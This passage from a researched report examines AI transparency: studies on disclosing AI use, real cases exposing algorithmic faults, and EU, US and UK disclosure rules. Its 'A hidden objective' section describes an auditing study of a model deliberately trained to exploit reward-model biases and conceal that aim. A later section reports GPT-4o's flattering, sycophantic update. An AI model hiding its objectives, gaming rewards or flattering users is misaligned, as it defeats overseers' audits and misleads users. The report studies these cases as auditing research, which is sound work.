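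These results have little bearing on interpretability research on large models, because its main readers are experts, who would look for faults rather than decide whether to take advice about bread.

Laypeople might still be reassured to hear that someone can follow a system's reasoning. Rosenberger and colleagues tested something close to this with 240 people and an imaginary sleep app that gives advice based on personal data. Participants were told that their data would be processed by a human expert, an AI with understandable reasoning (illustrated with a decision tree) or an AI with opaque reasoning (illustrated with a neural network). People were about equally willing to share their data in all three cases. Those who already trusted AI in general were more willing, especially when its reasoning was understandable. However, the participants didn't hand over any data, and they weren't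 told of a concrete benefit of the understandable AI, such as experts using it to find and correct a mistake.

### The cost of admitting to AI use

People overwhelmingly tell pollsters that they want to know when someone has used AI, but they tend to trust that person less when they find out. In all 13 experiments in Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), trust was lower when a person or organisation disclosed that it had used AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. They covered writing, analysis and art, and measured trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds.

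Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, because people who disclose AI use seem to be departing from what others consider a proper way to do the work. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded, when it was mandatory, and when people were told about the AI use beforehand. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

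Some of this lost trust may be deserved. If students find out that a professor used AI to grade essays they expected her to read, they learn something relevant about how seriously she takes their work. But if an analyst has AI check her arithmetic and her report becomes more accurate, a client who trusts the report less is making a mistake. The size of the drop in trust doesn't show whether it is deserved, so researchers would need to compare it with the quality of the work.

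The penalty gives people a reason to keep quiet. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their AI use later. Let *D* be the trust that a person loses by disclosing, *E* the larger loss if someone exposes her, and *p* the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about being trusted will stay silent whenever

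$$pE < D$$

If being exposed reduces trust twice as much as disclosing does, people who use AI lose less trust on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Voluntary disclosure therefore leaves honest people less trusted than those who successfully hide their AI use. A requirement to disclose would not remove the loss of trust, but it would spread it more evenly if people obeyed.

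The penalty may shrink as AI becomes more ordinary. Most of these experiments concern people who use AI in their own work. A bank that tells applicants it uses a credit model differs because applicants may already expect it to use software, and the notice can help them ask for reasons or a review.

### What readers preferred and what they trusted

News organisations have to decide whether to tell readers about their use of AI and how much detail to give. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested three levels of detail on 34 people recruited around a research campus. Each person read 12 short articles in three sessions, all attributed to fictional news outlets. In the first session nobody saw a notice about AI use, although ChatGPT had helped write every article. In the other two, 16 people saw a one-line notice on each article and 18 saw a detailed one.

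One of the short notices said the article was "largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The detailed notices listed the stages of work that involved AI, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, and could spend a token to see its source. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet. At the end, they saw both kinds of notice and said which they preferred.

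| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Tokens spent per article to see the source | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Readers who preferred this notice | Not an option | 11 | 22 |

Twice as many readers preferred the detailed notice as the short one, and one said it depended on how much AI the article involved. But the detailed notice was associated with lower trust in lifestyle articles and fewer subscriptions.

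This evidence is weak. Trust in political articles hardly changed, and the overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was significant only for articles written largely by AI, where 4 of 18 readers would subscribe after seeing detailed notices. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the later answers.

Prajod and colleagues call the result a trade-off between trust and transparency, and suggest that news organisations could favour short notices. That advice makes sense for an outlet that mainly wants to keep its readers' trust, but it is a poor guide to what readers should be told, because the detailed notices also revealed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the short notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed AI help with structure, language and suggestions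 for fact-checking. Some readers may have lost trust because they learned of AI use that the short notice left out.

The readers were not necessarily inconsistent either. A reader may want a detailed notice to help her decide which outlets to pay for, even if it doesn't make her like them more, just as someone shopping for a used car asks for its repair record to decide whether to buy it.

The extra interest in sources could be a sign that the notices worked, since checking is a sensible response to an article that AI helped write, but people gave mixed reasons for spending their tokens. When Prajod and colleagues asked them, 22 mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. Some had just wanted to see what the tokens did.

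Readers can also miss a notice. The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six who had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. Of the 11 readers who preferred a one-line notice, eight suggested a short one that they could expand for more detail. The BritainThinks participants had designed much the same thing for public bodies.

### Attitudes, knowledge and the ability to object

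The studies measured very different things, and most of them asked for opinions.

| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Attitudes or stated intentions | Henning and Langenbach; Grimmelikhuijsen; Boulu-Reshef and Louafi; Rosenberger and colleagues; Schilke and Reimann |
| Attitudes, and awareness or understanding as people reported it | Kizilcec; Rader and colleagues; Eslami and colleagues |
| Attitudes, and what people did in the experiment | *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*; Altintas and colleagues; Prajod and colleagues |
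| Detection of wrong suggestions | Janssen and colleagues |
| Success in contesting a decision | None |

The empty last row is a serious gap, because the main arguments for giving people reasons concern what they can do with them. No participant in these experiments had to find a mistake in their own case and persuade an authority to correct it. Fairness ratings are a poor substitute, as the German letters show. A mother who reads that all three nurseries are full can phone them to check. If she learns that she might have got a place further away, she can apply there. The sentence about applicable regulations gives her nothing to check or change. Participants asked to write her appeal would have got much more help from some letters than from others, even where they rated the decisions equally fair.

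## Which information has revealed faults in AI systems

Outside of experiments, people have challenged real systems in court, in the press and through regulators. These cases show what the challengers knew at the start, what they had to find out and what happened next. Most of the systems were far simpler than a language model, and some were just formulas.

### A risk model that the judges could not see

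SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked the records of Dutch public bodies to pick out people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The law stated the system's purpose and listed 17 categories of data. The government announced each project in its official gazette but kept the risk indicators and the model secret, and it had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them.

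A coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree. Each indicator added points, with more for unlikely circumstances, and a total above a set threshold produced a possible hit. The state refused to show the model or its indicators even to the judges, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

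In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found that it could not check the state's description of SyRI. It also could not tell whether the model put poor people or immigrants at a disadvantage, a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court held that the law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

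The court ruled against SyRI even though it accepted that the law's purpose was specific enough. It wanted either insight into the indicators, the model and how officials had validated them, or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of that insight. Nobody proved that SyRI had made mistakes or discriminated against anyone. The claimants exposed a different fault, the secrecy itself, which they could show from the text of the law.

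An earlier Dutch project, which compared welfare recipients' water use with their registered living arrangements, suggests what people might have said about the indicators if they had known what they were. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that someone with low water use may be frugal, collect rainwater or have a broken meter.

### Nationality as a sign of risk

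In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using another model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits to check manually. The model became part of a much larger scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Parents knew that officials had stopped their payments or demanded money back, but not that a model had scored them. The officials who handled the cases could not see the reasons for a score.

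Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes one of the model's inputs as "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers, journalists and the National Ombudsman had raised the alarm about how families were being treated more broadly. In May 2019, DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) relayed reports by RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw that the data protection authority was investigating whether officials used ethnic profiles to choose whom to check.

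The authority could demand records that journalists could not. In July 2020 it found that the tax office had processed nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and the tax office abandoned the model that month. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the office still held records of the dual nationality of more than 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, and that November the authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

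The use of nationality was the decisive fact, but the list of inputs did not reveal every fault. After parliament had the model published, an analysis in April 2022 found that a second indicator, "age-BSN", also had a discriminatory effect. The BSN is the number that identifies each person in Dutch government records. A parent who read "age-BSN" in a notice would probably not have guessed its effect. To find the problem, analysts had to examine the model and the people it selected, who were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

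Even a perfect account of the model would have left out much of what went wrong. The benefits agency studied what happened to people after the model selected them, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases, and applicants filed only 3,700 objections. About 5,500 of the people selected, or less than 7%, are recognised victims of the scandal.

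The agency's staff compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the first group more harshly. Among childcare claimants who had not fully answered a request for information, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group and to 14 of 197 in the other. In both groups, officials usually cut or stopped the benefit without first reminding the family. This fault was in the procedure around the model, so examining the model itself would not have revealed it.

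The agency was investigating itself in this study, though two outside professors reviewed the work. The comparison group for rent benefits turned out to be unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether the model's selections were correct. It therefore does not rule out that the model discriminated, but it supports Amnesty's view that the model was only one part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules and ruthless debt recovery.

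### Fewer hours of care in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced this with an algorithm that sorts people into groups with fixed hours. The department had published a notice about changes to the programme, but according to Midpage's summary of the plaintiffs' case, the notice never mentioned the new method. Recipients found out when a nurse typed in their answers and announced the result. One woman with cerebral palsy had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

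The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Some people went without food or stayed in soiled clothing. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, brought cases in federal and state court. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

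The plaintiffs thus won in state court because the department had not disclosed its use of the system. That made the victory fragile, since an agency that has failed to announce a rule can announce it and carry on. The department adopted an emergency rule within days. The judge held the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department later moved to a different system. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system declared 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

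The federal case exposed a different kind of fault. De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had helped design the tool, to use the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, to work out which group she belonged in. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. A contractor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later found that this had harmed about 19% of recipients. A separate coding error, involving cerebral palsy, had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

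The department could not have disclosed these errors in a notice, because it did not know about them. Individual appeals had not revealed them either. By De Liban's count, only 9 of 196 people who appealed at one stage had won, mostly on procedural grounds. The errors emerged only when a person who understood the algorithm looked at a real case and faced questions from a lawyer entitled to ask them.

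This is the strongest of the historical cases for looking inside a system. But the algorithm fits on about 20 pages and uses some 60 facts about a person, so an expert could follow it by hand during a break in a hearing, which nobody could do with a language model.

### Scores checked against later arrests

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts used it for years before outsiders tested it on a large scale. Defendants could learn their scores, and the tool's 137 questions, none of which asked about race, were publicly known. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2016 that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would describe the basics of its formula but not the exact calculations.

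ProPublica used public records requests to obtain the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked them against new charges over the next two years. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that only 20% of the people the tool expected to commit violent crimes did so. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly labelled black people high risk about twice as often as white people.

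Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right, as an invented example with two groups of 100 people shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were right | 60% | 60% |
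| Share wrongly labelled, among those not arrested again | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to get one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this happens. If *p* is the share of a group who are arrested again, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are right, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly labels is

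$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s$$

When *v* and *s* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too. Unless the tool is perfect, its makers have to decide which kind of equality matters more. Reading Northpointe's code would not have settled that question, because the answer depends on what a fair tool should do.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending but hardly changed the difference in wrong labels. Other researchers could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, whereas Northpointe had not published its formula.

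ProPublica had shown that outsiders can find a disparity without access to a model, but it had no power to make a court act on it, and the practical consequences were modest. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, provided they received a written warning about its limits, including the questions researchers had raised about minority defendants.

### The hospital that blamed its algorithm

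Nussberger and colleagues describe a vaccine case in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". Their description matches events at Stanford's university hospital in December 2020. Only seven of about 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated Covid-19 patients every day, were on the list for the first 5,000 doses. STAT (2020) reported that some administrators and senior doctors who worked from home were near the front of the list.

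Before the list came out, staff knew that the hospital would set an order of priority, but not how. Residents could see the fault from the results alone, which they obtained by comparing notes. About 100 residents and fellows protested. BigDATAwire (2020) reports that a hospital director told them "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" and that MIT Technology Review obtained a diagram of the formula.

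Stanford's vaccine formula gave points for age, job and public health guidance. Medical residents were mostly young, which lowered their scores. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) found that they also had no assigned location to use in the calculation, because they move between departments. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that the algorithm "was not, in fact, that complex".

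The hospital apologised within days and let departments choose who went first. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that more than 600 residents and fellows soon received a dose. No other case here ended so quickly. The residents could point to a clear disparity, they worked in the building where the decision was made, and the hospital needed them to come to work. Publishing the formula explained the mistake but was not needed to prove it. It also made the excuse harder to believe, since people had chosen the points and could have tested them on a list of staff.

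### What exposed each fault

A later Dutch investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined its model more closely than any of these. The group gained unusual access to a machine-learning model that the city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The journalists interviewed people who had been investigated and built typical profiles from their accounts, such as a mother struggling financially and a migrant man in crowded housing. They then entered these profiles into the model. The model's scores rose as the journalists added such details, and rose further when they changed the profiles to describe young people who spoke poor Dutch.

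| Case | Knowledge of use, data or criteria | Statistics of outcomes | Inspection of the code or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Decisive: the law showed what the state kept secret | None available | Refused, even to the court |
| Childcare benefits | Decisive: nationality was an input | Showed who was often selected | Revealed a second discriminatory indicator |
| Arkansas | Decided the state case | Large cuts prompted the lawsuits | Exposed two errors in the software |
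| COMPAS | Questions known, formula secret | Decisive | None |
| Stanford | Explained the result | Decisive: seven residents out of 1,300 | The formula was short enough to read |
| Rotterdam | Helped the journalists choose what to test | Supporting | Decisive: tests on the model itself |

Code or models helped expose faults in several cases, but nobody needed the methods of interpretability research. The Arkansas algorithm was a flowchart, and the Rotterdam journalists changed the inputs and watched how the scores changed, much as HireVue's staff do when they delete phrases from an interview. A statement of a system's purpose was never enough to expose a fault. Lawyers, regulators and journalists needed the criteria, the results or the model, and in most cases the organisation had not volunteered them.

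### The faults nobody found

These cases don't show that mechanistic explanations are unnecessary, because a fault becomes public only when the information people can get is enough to expose it. Suppose 50 systems have serious faults that are visible in their criteria or results, and another 50 have serious faults that can be found only by studying the model's internals. If outsiders find one in five of the first kind and none of the second, the record will contain ten cases. It would contain the same ten if there were 500 faults of the second kind or none.

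The same bias favours faults that affect people who can compare their experiences. Stanford's residents worked together, and disabled people in Arkansas talked to others in the programme. Rejected job applicants seldom meet, so a hiring tool could treat a group just as badly for years while each person saw only her own rejection.

To learn how often investigators miss a fault, researchers need to know the fault exists, which they can ensure by planting it.

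### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these mistakes. The researchers deliberately trained a language model to behave in whatever ways it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want it to.

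The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases. The model also exploited the biases they had left out, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of exploiting such biases and not just the specific behaviors they had rewarded. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

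Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, roughly as a customer can.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | 1 | 0 |
| Prompts and answers, weights and training data | 3 | 3 |

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. Using the autoencoders, investigators found features connected with reward models and their biases. They then knew what to search for in millions of words of training text, where they could find the invented documents.

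A statement of purpose would have been useless here, because the developers could truthfully have called the model a general assistant. Someone who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe would have had little reason to suspect that it shared a cause with dozens of other quirks. Outcome statistics might have revealed some of the quirks, but only to someone who thought to count them.

However, the experiment doesn't show that interpretability tools were necessary. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much each mattered. With only four teams, skill and luck may also have affected the outcome. Simpler methods also worked in follow-up tests by researchers who already knew the answer. For example, when they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the text could include information that the model wouldn't give as the assistant.

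The planted objective was probably easier to find than many accidental ones. The researchers had taught it through documents that spelled it out, so a search of the training data could reveal it. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model must decide when to stop looking. The experiment still supports giving auditors deep access, including access to training data, which may matter as much as tools for reading a model's internals.

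### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

A month after that experiment, an accidental fault appeared in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

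OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. Users exposed the fault by posting their conversations, so the model's behaviour was the decisive information, as in the COMPAS and Stanford cases.

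Only OpenAI could look for the cause. Its staff reviewed their training changes and concluded that several, each of which had looked useful alone, had combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The company presented this as its best judgement and did not trace the flattery through the model's internals. Outsiders could not test the explanation because they had no access to the training records.

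The suspected cause, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to earn users' approval, takes no technical knowledge to understand. If OpenAI had announced this before the release, a critic might well have predicted that ChatGPT would flatter users. But the critic could not have known how strong the flattery would be, since OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

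## Whether required disclosures are made, used and checked

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for every new general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, no EU law required it to publish anything about its training data. Other laws require employers and public bodies to disclose that they use AI. The case for disclosure depends on organisations obeying such laws, someone reading the disclosures and someone being able to tell whether they are true.

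### What the EU requires today

The EU AI Act divides disclosure duties between developers and deployers. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these rules, so only some of the disclosure duties apply now.

| Duty | Who must tell whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
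| Say that a chatbot or similar system is AI (Article 50) | Developers tell users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Developers tell anyone with the right software | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |
| Label deepfakes (Article 50) | Deployers tell the audience | In force since 2 August 2026 |
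| Say that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people (Article 26) | Deployers tell decision subjects; employers also tell workers and their representatives | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Register high-risk systems (Articles 49 and 71) | Developers and public bodies tell the public | Apparently in force, but the database is not ready |
| Summarise training data (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models tell the public | In force for models released since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |

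Anyone in the EU who writes to a company's chatbot has a right to be told that it is a chatbot, unless this is obvious. A job applicant whose interview is scored by software won't have a similar right under the EU's AI Act for another year. The GDPR already requires notice of fully automated decisions with serious effects, but many employers leave the final decision to a person.

The notice will also contain little information when it comes. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to tell people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". A non-binding recital adds that deployers should mention the system's purpose and the type of decision. The BritainThinks participants wanted a description, the purpose and a way to ask questions, so a notice that met only the binding requirement would omit most of what they prioritised.

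Some applicants may wait much longer than a year. If a developer puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the high-risk rules won't apply to private employers that use it, even if they buy it after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warn that companies could rush their riskiest systems to market to avoid the rules. The exemption will matter less if developers redesign their products often. HireVue's move from counting words to using a language model, for example, would probably have counted as a significant change.

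### A register without a database

Developers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, most entries will be public, searchable by software and easy to navigate. Public bodies must also register their own use of these systems, but private companies don't have to. A benefits claimant could look up her welfare office, but a job applicant who found HireVue in the database couldn't see which employers use it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

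Companies have nowhere to register high-risk AI systems yet. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported in July that the Commission would not have the database ready until the second half of 2027. The amending law postponed most duties for high-risk systems but not the separate article on registration, which Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists as formally applicable since August. But the law also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether companies that fail to register are breaking the law.

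The database will also list some systems whose developers say they are not high-risk. A developer can exempt a hiring tool, for example, if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for these systems, but Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* notes that lawmakers kept it and asked for less information. They deleted two items, including a short summary of why the developer considers the system exempt, so the public will learn which exemption a developer claims but not the reasons for it. National authorities can still demand the full assessment, so the change mostly affects journalists and campaigners, who would have been the most likely to challenge a weak claim.

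### Employers that posted nothing

New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when organisations exempt themselves without telling anyone. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to choose among candidates have had to get an annual independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor calculates

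$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants, journalists and regulators to react to the figure.

People have had few figures to react to. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, each from less than 5% of the employers.

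The 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may not use such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has decided it is exempt from one that is ignoring the law, because neither publishes anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

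A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that many were in breach. The audit covered the city consumer protection department's enforcement of the law over its first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in that time, and when the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about them, staff sent most of the calls to the wrong place.

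There were only two complaints in a city of more than eight million people, more likely because applicants can't complain about a tool they have never heard of than because most employers were complying. An agency therefore can't enforce a duty to notify by waiting for complaints, and has to inspect employers itself. It would also help to make employers publish any claim that they are exempt, as the EU plans to do for developers. Inspectors could then start with the doubtful claims.

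### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Governments can probably disclose their own systems more easily than they can make employers disclose theirs. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that public bodies fill in and publish on the government's website. It grew out of the research in which BritainThinks had people rank nine categories of information. The government first published the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024.

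One early record, from the Food Standards Agency, describes a tool the agency developed to predict which food businesses are likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils can decide where to inspect first. The record follows the standard's template, whose current version has fields that at least partly cover all nine categories.

| Category | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Description | A short summary and a detailed account, including the tool's place in the decision |
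| Purpose | Benefits, the previous process, alternatives considered |
| Risks | Risks and the steps taken against them |
| Impact | Summaries of any impact assessments |
| Data | Datasets, their sources and who has access |
| Contact | An email address, and how to appeal |
| Human oversight | How people review the output, and their training |
| Technical details | Type of model, performance, maintenance |
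| Commercial information | Supplier and type of procurement, but not the cost |

The standard also adopts the participants' two tiers, but its first tier is a short summary at the top of the same web page rather than a notice sent to the people affected. A café owner who wondered why inspectors had come early could learn that a model may have ranked her business only if she thought to search for the page.

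BritainThinks predicted that publishing information would have little effect on public knowledge or trust because few people would look for it, and that signs, letters and local announcements would have more effect. There is little evidence about who reads the records today. The participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records for them, which is only possible if the records are reasonably complete.

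The official register was far from complete at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory for departments. The Public Law Project, a charity, keeps its own register, compiled partly from freedom of information requests. It opened in 2023 with more than 40 tools, while the official collection held a handful. The official register has grown since, but neither list can show how many systems are missing from both.

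The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. The register grew much larger, but when the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were registered. Many were still experiments, and registration was not yet compulsory, so the organisations had not necessarily broken any rule. But a citizen who found nothing in the register would have been wrong to conclude that the government wasn't using AI. The auditors could measure the gap because they had the authority to ask every organisation what it used. This is a better method than counting what organisations choose to publish.

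### Summaries of training data

The EU's rule on training data has produced more disclosures than New York's law, though many of them are of little use. Developers must summarise their training data in a template from the Commission's AI Office, covering public and private datasets, websites they crawled, data from users, and synthetic data. They must also describe how they respected copyright and removed illegal content. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*, they must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, by the time they release it in the EU. The template requires less detail about licensed data.

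The AI Office could not enforce the rule for the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reported 39. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, partly because one summary can cover several models. Still, the rise from five to 39 suggests that companies waited until they faced fines.

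Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary for transparency and usefulness against 242 criteria. Transparency covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it, for instance to enforce their copyright. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness, 26 got a grade in the C range, and 27 got a D+ or worse. The best came mostly from small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+.

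In August, the lab complained that most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No developer named the websites it had crawled itself, although the template includes a question about them. Some wrote that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers couldn't tell whether they did. The lab also criticized OpenAI for putting its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

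A novelist could not learn from such a summary whether a company trained on her website. A general reader might get more from it, since it shows whether the company trains on its users' conversations or on text produced by other models. The grades reflect the law's main purpose, which is to help people enforce rights, so a summary graded D+ may still be useful to some readers.

Since January 2026, California has required similar disclosures from developers who offer generative AI to the state's residents. They must post a "high-level summary" on their websites that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal information, and roughly how many items they contain. The law doesn't require a list of crawled websites and sets no penalty of its own. Developers don't have to file the summary with a regulator, so anyone measuring compliance has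 to search for the summaries one by one, as the researchers in Dublin did. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

### Scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on what they disclose, whether or not the law requires it. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators include whether a company names its main data sources, reports the energy used in training and explains how it enforces its rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025.

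| Year | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' own search for six |

The averages aren't strictly comparable, though they suggest that companies became more open and then less so. In 2024 companies could score points for new information in the reports they sent to the researchers, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns about the new criteria.

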